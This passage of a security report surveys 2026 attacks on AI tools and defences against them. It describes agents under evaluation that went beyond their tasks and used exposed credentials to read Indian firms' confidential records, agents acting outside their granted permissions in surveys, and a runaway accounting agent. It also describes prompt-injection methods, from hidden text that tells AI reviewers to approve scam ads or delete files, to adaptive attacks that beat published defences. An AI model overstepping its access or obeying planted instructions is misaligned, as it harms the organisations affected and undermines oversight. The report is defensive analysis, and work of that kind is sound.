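The most serious criminal campaign against AI software in 2026 involves TeamPCP, a group that Google tracks as UNC6780. In late March the group claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used projects, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The projects included Trivy, which scans software for vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM, which connects applications to language models from different companies.

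The group UNC6780 gained access to software projects through altered packages and malicious pull requests. It then hid a program in the projects that stole credentials from software build systems, including keys to cloud accounts and tokens for code repositories. UNC6780 made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated many cases for affected organisations.

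None of those steps requires fooling a model. But Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which summarises a later Mandiant report, says that UNC6780 also used prompt injection against coding assistants and against security scanners that use language models. A successful injection could presumably make such a scanner pass a malicious package as safe. The article gives no example of an assistant or scanner that followed the injected instructions.

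Google's May report says that intruders who reach an organisation's AI systems "could" use its models and tools to find and steal sensitive information, or to explore the network. The report presents this as a possibility, and does not say that UNC6780 did it.

By September, UNC6780 was targeting coding assistants more directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes Dustmaker, a credential stealer that plants or alters files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use, where developers rarely notice changes. Dustmaker also steals tokens that let the group publish altered packages, which pass automated trust checks because the publisher's credentials are genuine. SiliconANGLE reports that the group has also published tampered copies of Model Context Protocol servers, programs that give agents access to tools and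 data.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Google, including Mandiant. It is first-hand and from real investigations, which makes it stronger than a vendor's demonstration. But outsiders can't check which thefts, if any, depended on a manipulated model, and Mandiant sells the services it recommends.

Another campaign suggests that attackers don't always need to plant a command. A repost on longform.social describes PromptMink, which the security company ReversingLabs attributes to the North Korean group Famous Chollima. The attackers design malicious packages so that AI coding agents are more likely to find and choose them. ReversingLabs compares this to the older practice of tricking human developers into using malicious packages. The tactic also resembles the false consultation notes in the medical experiments, which contained no command for a filter to find.

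### Salesloft Drift: stolen connections

Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, offers an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce records. These connections use OAuth tokens, which let one program act in another without the user's password.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that linked Drift to other applications, according to a client alert from the law firm McDermott (*Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*). From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to take data from customers' Salesforce systems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 9 August, the attackers also read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes through Drift's email connection, according to Wiz.

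Most of the stolen data consisted of names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, according to ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach*. McDermott reports that some affected companies believe the attackers wanted contact and support information to use in later attacks. Google attributes the thefts to a group it calls UNC6395. Another group claimed responsibility, but investigators had not verified the claim when ThaiCERT wrote.

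The thieves could use Drift's connections without sending its chat agent a message, because a token works for whoever holds it. A model that resisted every injection would have made no difference, and David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges wouldn't have applied. The first reported use of the tokens came weeks after they were stolen, so replacing them in July would have prevented the Salesforce thefts, but somebody would have had to know about or suspect the token theft.

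The breach still matters for embedded models because a company that adds a chat agent may give its supplier standing access to customer records and email. A single intrusion at the supplier can then expose hundreds of companies, even if the attack does not spread from one agent to another. The figure of 700 refers to potentially affected organisations, not confirmed thefts.

Thieves can also sell access to the models. Business Standard describes an attacker who sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models through a company's compromised account within two minutes, before a limit slowed the traffic. The security company CrowdStrike said many of the requests appeared to come from the attacker's own customers. UNC6780 also sells stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The immediate harm is a bill for somebody else's usage. Whether the buyer could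 also reach the company's data would depend on what else the stolen credentials opened.

### Agents under test that entered live systems

On 15 October 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, disclosed that AI companies had told it their agents had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations "during research and evaluation activity". According to the CERT-In advisory, quoted in *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026), the agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in application settings and public code, and through cloud accounts with excessive permissions.

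A senior official described two of the cases to The Indian Express. In one, agents working with information from an American company went beyond their task and reached systems linked to an IT services firm in Noida that had done work for the company. In the other, agents came across passwords that an enterprise had stored in plain text. The official said the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company responded to the newspaper's request for comment, and CERT-In's advisory does not name a developer.

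The Noida case shows how an agent can cross from one organisation to another through a business relationship, even when no attacker has planted anything. The American company could give the agents information, but it could not give permission on behalf of its supplier. CERT-In also reports that agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations. They would not have needed to communicate, since each new run could find the key in public code.

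Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that CERT-In did not disclose how many organisations or records were involved, so the scale is difficult to judge. The official said the damage was relatively limited because the AI companies had found the activity and alerted the government in time.

NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* lists a breach of an Australian government system, intrusions into US government sites, and the attack on Hugging Face as similar incidents. All of these involved agents that left their testing environments, not assistants that an outsider had manipulated.

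### An accounting agent that ran up a bill

An agent can also cause harm without entering anyone else's system. In a case study from Mandiant's report, which Help Net Security summarises, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls to other software in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

Mandiant does not attribute the accounting agent's loop to an attacker, but an outsider who could trigger the same loop would cause the same loss. The compromised account in the CrowdStrike case hit a limit after two minutes. A similar limit on the accounting agent would have reduced the bill, whatever started the loop.

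### How closely the incidents match the threat models

The table compares the incidents by whether planted instructions played a part and how each one reached further systems.

| Incident | Planted instructions | Route to further systems | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Yes, but the code failed to run | An official software release | None |
| Cline | Probably | Shared storage, then a stolen publishing token | An unrequested program on developers' computers |
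| UNC6780 | Yes, with unclear results | Altered software and stolen credentials | Credential theft that led to extortion |
| Salesloft Drift | No | Stolen tokens | Theft of mostly contact data |
| CERT-In's disclosures | None reported | Exposed credentials and excessive permissions | Agents read confidential records |
| Accounting agent | None reported | None | About $50,000 and disrupted transactions |

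Multi-stage attacks do happen outside laboratories. If the usual account of the Cline incident is right, an attack that began with a stranger's text reached an agent, then a release process and finally other people's computers, crossing more boundaries than most demonstrations on commercial products. However, only the first step depended on a model following an instruction. The attacker then used shared files and a stolen token, which would have been just as useful if the initial access had come from an ordinary software flaw.

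No report of these incidents describes the stages specific to promptware, in which an instruction stays in an assistant's memory, fetches new commands from its author or copies itself from one assistant to another. The attacks spread through software releases and stolen or exposed credentials. This pattern fits the threat model of a compromised supplier, and OWASP's warnings about identity and privilege, much better than it fits Morris II.

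Attackers may prefer more reliable methods, such as using a valid token, because a model might ignore a planted instruction. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed in May that attackers had not achieved "breakthrough capabilities" for getting past the core security of the leading models and were using traditional supply-chain methods instead. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in March, found that the most pressing problems were rarely new kinds of attack on AI. Its examples of prompt injection came from Mandiant's own tests of clients' systems. One client had asked its security team to guard against model theft, although its application used another company's model.

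The known incidents may also reflect what investigators know how to look for. Using a stolen token leaves connection records, which incident responders have examined for years. A successful prompt injection may leave only a sentence in a model's input, and an organisation that doesn't keep those inputs can't find it afterwards. Developers' tools probably appear so often partly because much of the activity on them is public. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* could draw on the actor's history on the code-hosting site GitHub. Nobody outside a hospital could reconstruct an attack on its records assistant this way.

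Both explanations are probably partly true, and the incidents alone can't show how much each contributes. The incidents justify treating credentials as the first priority for now, but planted instructions may not remain a minor part of real attacks, since Mandiant has already seen criminals try them.

### How automated the attacks are

The threat models also predict attacks that run without a person directing each step. There is good evidence that attackers who use their own AI run such attacks. CERT-In found a financially motivated campaign that used publicly available AI tools and ran several agents at once. According to The Indian Express, the time between first access and final impact fell from several days to a few hours. Victims who had only partly repaired their systems suffered another attack within days.

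Google documented a campaign in which criminals went from compromising an organisation's cloud systems to running a mass credential theft in less than six hours. SecurityBrief reports that they gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of agent instructions, and the system then handled scanning and troubleshooting with little manual input. The campaign was not fully autonomous, because people chose its purpose and supplied the instructions. Google said it had not observed fully autonomous attacks against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE.

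These incidents make a kill chain less useful to defenders. A plan to stop an attack at a later stage depends on having time to notice the earlier stages, and an organisation that reviews its logs once a day would have missed the whole six-hour campaign. The incidents do not show that hijacked assistants have begun attacking one another unprompted.

### Hospitals and infrastructure, and what silence can mean

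None of these incidents involved an outsider manipulating a hospital's or infrastructure operator's embedded model. The closest reports concern theft. Infosecurity Magazine describes extortion groups that stole AI models, prompts and source code from companies in several sectors, including healthcare and pharmaceuticals, and threatened to publish the material. Google attributes a separate espionage campaign to a Chinese state group that sought AI research at institutions, including medical ones in North America.

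Such thefts could make later manipulation easier. Many laboratory attacks assumed that the attacker knew which tools an assistant had, and stolen prompts or source code might reveal them. But someone who stole a hospital supplier's prompts would still have to do much more to change a patient's treatment, and nothing in these reports suggests that the thieves tried to.

The lack of a reported hospital case is weak evidence that no such attack has occurred. CERT-In says that none of the Indian organisations noticed the agents in their systems. The AI companies were able to find the intrusions during internal reviews because the agents were theirs. If an outsider manipulated a hospital's own assistant, the relevant records might exist only in the hospital's logs. Indian organisations must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, according to NDTV, so the rule doesn't cover incidents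 that nobody notices.

CERT-In's finding covers only the cases that AI companies disclosed, so it can't be used as a general rate of detection. Organisations that caught an agent themselves might appear in other reports or in none. But the pattern also appears outside India. External researchers alerted Amazon to the problem in its extension, and Cline did not address Khan's private warning for 39 days.

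Manipulated assistants may be harder to notice than those intrusions. In experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues, when a document made an agent install malware, the agent usually still gave the user a correct answer. Hospital staff could mistake a false allergy entry for a clerical error and correct it, with little reason to ask whether a model had written it.

A lack of public reports is stronger evidence that a kind of attack hasn't happened if such attacks are easy to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 attacks of one kind have taken place and that each has an independent 5% chance of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the chance is 50%, the probability falls to about one in a million. A lack of reports is therefore reasonably good evidence that no attack has shut down a city's water supply, which people would easily notice,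 but much weaker evidence that no attack has altered notes in patients' records.

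## How common attacks and exposed agents are, from web scans and surveys

Incident reports can't show how common attacks are, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Researchers have also scanned the public web for planted instructions and surveyed organisations about what their agents have done. In the scans, planted instructions were rare and mostly crude, yet 90% of organisations in one survey reported a security incident involving agents within a year.

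### Google's scan of the public web

In 2026 Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Most are static pages such as blogs and forums. The archive contains little social media because it skips sites that require a login.

Google first used software to search for phrases common in prompt injections. It then used its Gemini model to check whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results. These checks were necessary because most matches were harmless, typically articles explaining prompt injection to other researchers.

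Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add context to their summaries or to recommend the owner's business over its rivals. Others wanted to keep AI away, and one tried to lure it to a page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted the files of anyone whose assistant followed them. Google considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work, and it saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

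The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each snapshot. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is 50% larger than one of 2 billion, so a difference in size alone could produce a 32% rise. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, which is plausible, but this figure is weak evidence for it.

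### The numbers behind a similar scan

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the absolute numbers that Google's post lacks. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, an article on Google's findings and similar ones from the company Forcepoint, describes the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, though confirmed injections were still rare in the October 2025 snapshot.

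The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the scan. One site owner can add the same line to every page, and a single template appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts. A few owners could therefore cause a large rise or fall in the number of pages, which is another reason to be cautious about Google's 32% figure.

Khodayari and colleagues added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table sorts them by apparent purpose, and some have more than one.

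| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Nine of the 13 data theft attempts targeted the model's standing instructions, and four targeted other secrets. In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 81% of the injections on their own sites, and less than 2% came from visitors' comments and posts. Most of this activity looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content, and little of it seems to be outsiders trying to get into connected systems.

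However, Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed false statements that contain no recognisable command, such as the planted notes that misled medical models in experiments. Scans of the public web are also likely to miss many of the attacks that matter to hospitals and companies, because outsiders can't scan mailboxes, ticket queues or patient records. An attacker targeting a particular hospital, for example, would probably email it.

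### Unit 42's catalogue of live pages

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes 12 attempts to manipulate AI systems through live websites. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such attacks. In one case, from December 2025, a scam advertisement for "military" glasses contained hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. Other pages were designed to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to the attacker's account.

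Unit 42's catalogue makes the web look more dangerous than the academic scan does. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of the attackers' aims in the catalogue, whereas only about 1% of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found tried to make a system run a harmful command. Unit 42 studied detections from its own systems, which may come across more malicious sites than a general crawl. It also reports percentages without a total. The three most common aims (28.6%, 14.2% and 9.5%) would fit six, three and two cases out of 21, so the share for data destruction may represent very few pages.

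Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a crude command to delete everything is rated "critical" even if no agent would run it. Unit 42 says criminals are "actively" weaponising the technique, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an ad-checking system in real use.

### Planted text is only an attempt

A scan can show how many instructions have been planted, but not how many agents read them, obey them and have the permissions to carry them out. Khodayari and colleagues tested some of the injections they found on 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when given plain text, but compliance fell to 0.2–1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

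The number of planted pages can overstate or understate the damage they cause. A thousand pages do no damage if no agent visits them. If 10,000 agents read a single page and 1% follow its instructions, 100 agents are hijacked. To estimate compromises, researchers would need to know how often agents with permissions useful to an attacker read these pages, and the companies that run the agents hold that information.

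### ServiceNow's 90%

In October 2026 ServiceNow published a survey of more than 3,700 security and technology leaders in 20 countries. All were vice-presidents or above, and 97% worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $250 million. Nine in ten organisations experienced an "agentic AI security incident" in the past year, and 36% of those contained it in under 24 hours.

ServiceNow's announcement doesn't define "incident". It also promotes the company's own product for monitoring agents and shutting them down, so ServiceNow gains from reporting a high number. But the company knows the problem well, because AppOmni's demonstrations had shown that ServiceNow's own agents could cause such incidents.

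Results from the UK and India are similar. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* gives the British figure, and ETV Bharat's *Majority Of Indian Firms Hit By AI Agent Incident* (2026) reports 92% among 500 Indian leaders. Because nearly all respondents report an incident, the question is of little use for distinguishing well-protected organisations from badly protected ones.

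The size of these organisations may explain part of the result. In the global survey, 49% ran between 100 and 999 agents and 35% ran more than 1,000. If a company has 500 agents, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing an incident during the year, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. So 90% of large companies could have an incident even if any one agent rarely causes one.

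### Narrower questions get lower numbers

Other surveys asked about more specific events. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* covers one that the research firm EMA ran for the security company Cequence. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, ran two surveys with vendor funding. Token Security paid for the one reported by The Paypers, and Zenity paid for the one in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*. Older results come from SailPoint, reported by Tech Edition (2025), and from NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security* (2025).

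| What organisations reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| An agentic AI security incident | 90% | ServiceNow |
| An AI-related security issue or warning sign | About 75% | Help Net Security |
| An agent acting outside its intended scope, including near-misses | 65% | Global Security Mag |
| A security incident related to agents | Nearly two-thirds | The Paypers |
| An agent exceeding its intended permissions | 53% | Cloud Security Alliance |
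| An agent acting outside its scope, with measurable business impact | 29% | Global Security Mag |
| Agents that had been manipulated | 23% | Tech Edition |
| A security breach related to agents | About 20% | NeuralTrust |

Part of the difference may be real growth, since the two lowest figures date from 2025, when fewer companies used agents. Differences between the samples may also contribute. EMA's survey is the best evidence that the wording of a question affects the result, because the same organisations supplied both of its figures. Of the 65% that had seen an agent overstep, more than half had caught it before it did any damage.

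None of these surveys is fully independent. Vendors paid for or ran nearly all of them, and the interpretation in the article on the 1,100 decision-makers comes from an executive at Illumio, another security company. The small numbers are also a reason for caution. NeuralTrust questioned just over 160 security leaders, so one in five is about 32 organisations. It reports that 13% of these organisations expected losses above $10 million, which would be about four. Losses that large would be remarkable, and the figures are the respondents' own estimates.

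### How many agents are exposed

Organisations often don't know which agents they have. In ServiceNow's survey, 29% had found agents in production that nobody had registered or known about. The share was 24% in Britain and 37% in India. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 82% had found unknown agents. The results probably differ so much because the surveys defined unknown agents differently, since an experiment on an employee's laptop is easier to overlook than an agent in a production system.

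Claims about visibility vary just as much. In ServiceNow's survey, 57% said they had a full record of their agents and a process for tracking changes, while IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that only 23% of more than 1,600 leaders claimed full visibility. Rubrik, the company behind that survey, suspected that even 23% was too high. ServiceNow's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. Some 76% said they had a complete, current map of what every agent could access, so at least 19% claimed such a map without claiming a full, up-to-date record of their agents. Similarly, 84% of the 1,100 decision-makers claimed visibility into how AI reaches data and systems, but only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes.

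EMA also found that only 34% of organisations check whether an agent is authorised at the moment it acts. Most of the rest review permissions periodically or set them once. The Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of a compromised scheduling component depends on the same weakness. Organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent projects, and many of those agents still had working credentials. Forgotten credentials are a concern after the Salesloft Drift thefts.

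Whether a stranger can attack an unregistered agent depends on whether it reads content from outsiders and what it can do afterwards, and the published figures don't cover either. A registered agent that reads public sales enquiries may be a greater risk than an unregistered one that only tidies a spreadsheet.

### Why 90% can coexist with so few public attacks

Many of the incidents reported in the surveys are not attacks. About a quarter of the 1,100 decision-makers said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares said an agent had accessed data it shouldn't have or started an action nobody approved. All of this can happen without an attacker if an administrator gives an agent the wrong permissions. Mandiant's runaway accounting agent would presumably count as an incident too.

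Companies also have little reason to publicise an incident that only they know about. In EMA's survey, only about 4% of the organisations first learned of an incident from a customer or outside partner. Most of the others could have handled theirs privately.

A significant number of attacks could still be secret. If planted text had spread to a second system in only 1% of the 3,330 organisations that make up 90% of the 3,700 respondents, there would be about 33 cases, far more than have been publicly reported. The survey can't show whether the true number is 33 or zero. Respondents that don't keep their agents' inputs couldn't tell either, and some successful attacks may be missing even from the 90%.

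### What would settle it

The most useful measurement would be an independent audit of a random sample of organisations. For a set period, each organisation would log everything its agents read and every tool they called. Auditors could count the planted instructions that arrived, the ones the model followed, the resulting actions that were completed and the attacks that reached another system. They would record accidents separately and report rates per agent and per thousand inputs, so that a company with 1,000 agents wouldn't automatically look less safe than one with ten.

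The auditors would also need to estimate how many attacks they were missing, which they could do by planting harmless test instructions without telling the reviewers where. If the reviewers found 10 of 20, they would probably be missing about half of the real attacks too, provided that those were no harder to spot than the tests. If the reviewers could reliably detect attacks and found none in 300 randomly chosen organisations, the true share affected during that period would probably be below 1%.

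Measuring how common attacks and exposed agents are in hospitals and infrastructure would require separate samples. ServiceNow mentions agents in hospitals, airports and factories in its announcement but gives no separate results for them, and a survey of organisations with revenue above $250 million will include few small-town water utilities. A hospital audit would be harder to arrange because the assistant's inputs contain patients' records, so the auditors might have to work inside the hospital and publish only totals.

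## What defences achieve when tested

Researchers can test a defence by attacking the same system with it on and off and comparing the results, although nobody knows how often attackers try to manipulate a hospital's or a company's assistant. A useful test measures both how often attacks succeed and how much legitimate work the system still completes, because a filter that blocked every incoming email would stop every attack that arrives by email but would also block legitimate messages. The result also depends on whether the attacker in the test can change tactics in response to the defence.

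### Developers' results with protections on

Developers train their models to ignore planted instructions, then add software that checks what the model reads and does. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for its Claude Opus 5 model with and without this software. The software includes what Anthropic calls probes, which inspect the result of a tool call, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Some products also offer "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

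The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. The coding and computer-use tests used probes, and the browsing test used auto mode.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios with any success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
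| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The last two columns can give very different impressions. In the coding test with probes on, only about 14 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, but an attacker who could try 200 times got through in a tenth of the scenarios.

In the browsing test, the added software sometimes mattered more than the model. Attacks on another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without the added software and in none with auto mode on.

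The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about the browsing result. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable ones could still be as high as about 2.3%. The result also depends on how good the attackers were. According to VentureBeat, results Anthropic published in February showed no successes in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment. In the July coding test, without safeguards, attackers succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios when it used extended reasoning and 38 of 40 when it did not. The July test was probably harder, since the newer model is unlikely to have been so much weaker.

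Even the July coding test did not use the strongest possible attacker. Its attacking software used what it had learned from earlier models against Opus 5, and an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic argues that real attackers are usually at a disadvantage because they don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts increase their chance of detection. This applies to someone who emails an unfamiliar hospital, but less to someone attacking a widely sold product, which they can buy and practise on unobserved.

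OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a large improvement. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures may understate how often other attacks would succeed, because OpenAI used the same automated approach to train its models and to test them. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested Astra with safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks collected in public competitions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

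Anthropic reports that Opus 5, without safeguards, scored 2.0% over 15 attempts on another version of the Gray Swan test. The two figures are not directly comparable because the versions contain different attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the version Anthropic used and 27.0% on OpenAI's.

In Anthropic's version of the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. It is probably lower because some scenarios are easy to attack and others withstand nearly every attempt.

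TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's earlier figures count successful attempts in test environments, not the chance that a company will suffer a breach. The other percentages here don't measure that chance either.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks designed around each defence. The researchers, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, bypassed all 12, most of them with success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

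The difference came from how the defences were attacked. Researchers had usually tested them with a fixed set of known attacks, or with automated attacks designed for something else. Nasr and colleagues used software that repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and revised the attack. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model's internals. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can defeat these defences, but not how much it would cost or how often an outsider could manage it. The results can't be used to rank the defences either, because the researchers tested them on different tasks.

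David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Another approach assumes that untrusted content will sometimes mislead a model, and limits the harm that can result. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH, as one of the first major works on preventing prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, separates planning a task from reading untrusted content.

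Suppose the supervisor at the water utility asks the maintenance assistant to draft a work order from a contractor's latest email and attach last week's pressure readings. In a system built like CaMeL, the request would go through four steps:

1. A planning model sees the supervisor's request but not the email. It writes out the steps, which are to fetch the email, extract the job and the date, fetch the readings and create the draft.
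2. A second model reads the email and fills in the job and the date. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email can't make it call one.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it. The date carries a label showing that it came from the contractor, and the readings carry one that restricts them to staff.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against rules that the utility has written. One rule might forbid sending plant readings to anyone outside the company.

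An instruction in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model finished before anyone opened the email. The rules in the fourth step don't depend on a model's judgement, so rewording the attack doesn't get round them. But if the contractor lies about the job, the draft will contain the lie.

The fixed plan also makes the assistant less flexible. If the supervisor asks it to "do whatever the contractor's email says", the planning model can't set out the steps in advance. Somebody has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Rules that are too strict will block legitimate work or make the assistant keep asking the supervisor for permission.

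### AgentVisor: a second model checks each action

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read everything and plan as it goes, but uses a second model to check each tool call before it runs. The second model receives the standing instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short summary of earlier steps. It doesn't receive the raw email or web page, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly.

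The checker first tests whether the assistant should be using this tool. It then tests whether the call serves the user's request, which should catch an assistant that forwards files when the user wanted a summary. Finally, it compares details such as the recipient's address with those the user gave. If a call fails any of these tests, the checker returns the reason, and the assistant can propose one more call. In the version the paper recommends, this second call runs unchecked.

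The researchers compared AgentVisor with eight other defences. The table shows some results for agents built on GPT-4o, an older model, under the most effective of seven indirect attacks.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | 90.0% | 58.2% | 17.6% |
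| Mark which text is data (spotlighting) | 62.5% | 61.0% | 0.3% |
| Filter that ends the task when it detects an injection | 40.0% | 19.8% | 3.6% |
| AgentVisor | 85.0% | 63.8% | 0.7% |

The filter stopped most attacks, but when there was no attack, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks with the filter as without it. AgentVisor did not measurably reduce the number of tasks completed in this test, although the sample was small. All the scores without an attack are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used 40 tasks. AgentVisor also increased the average time per task from 6.5 seconds to 9.1 seconds.

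Much of AgentVisor's usefulness comes from letting the agent try again. In a separate comparison, the agent completed 67% of tasks under indirect attack when it could retry, but only 13% when the checker blocked the call without allowing a retry.

The evidence for AgentVisor's security is weaker than the 0.7% figure suggests. The other six indirect attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-4o with no defence, so tests using them could show little improvement. Spotlighting did better than AgentVisor against the strongest attack, yet it was one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed. Ying and colleagues tested an attack aimed at the checker that never succeeded, but it was far less demanding than the adaptive attacks Nasr and colleagues used. An attacker might try to get an instruction to the checker through the summary of earlier steps, because part of that summary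 describes what the tools returned.

AgentVisor and CaMeL both compare actions with a trusted request, but the maintenance assistant often has no such request. It processes emails as they arrive, under a standing instruction to draft work orders from them. A false order would pass all three of AgentVisor's checks, because creating orders is the assistant's job, the email contains a request for one and the pump number matches. For assistants that start work by themselves, these designs can stop unexpected actions but not expected actions based on false information.

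### Checks on actions in commercial products

Some commercial products now check actions as well as input. Anthropic's auto mode, available across its products that use its Chrome connectors, relies on a classifier model that can make mistakes, whereas CaMeL uses written rules. Microsoft's FIDES is closer to CaMeL and controls where information can flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Microsoft designed it to prevent indirect injection with fixed rules instead of a model's estimate.

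### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Permissions limit the damage when every check on the model has failed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of an employee's account. The agent should receive short-lived credentials that work only for the current task, and the connected system should check each request independently.

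The guide gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a software subscription is about to lapse. The supplier is approved, the amount is below the payment limit, and renewing would help the agent continue its work. But the renewal commits the company to a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. A list of permitted tools and amounts would allow the payment, so OpenAI recommends defining permissions by task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

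The water utility already follows part of this advice, because its maintenance assistant has its own account with no rights to payroll. The utility would also have to watch for connector updates. OpenAI warns that an update can add a write function to a connector that was read-only when a company approved it, so new functions should stay off until somebody reviews them.

The guide contains recommendations but no test results. The best evidence for narrow permissions comes from the experiments described earlier. In Kearns's medical application, for example, a short list of permitted tools stopped every attempt to misuse a tool but few attempts to falsify a diagnosis.

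### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to decide when permissions are too broad. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta based the rule partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft but extended the third to cover any change the agent can make, so the rule also covers attacks that alter records. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says a person must approve the agent's actions or the company must find another reliable way to check them.

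The maintenance assistant has all three, because it reads emails from strangers, queries plant data and writes draft orders. Requiring the supervisor's approval satisfies the rule only if nothing acts on a draft before she approves it. If another agent ordered spare parts from unapproved drafts, the system would break the rule even though the assistant had not changed.

The utility could instead remove one of the properties:

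| Property removed | Change to the assistant | What an attacker could still do | What the utility would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
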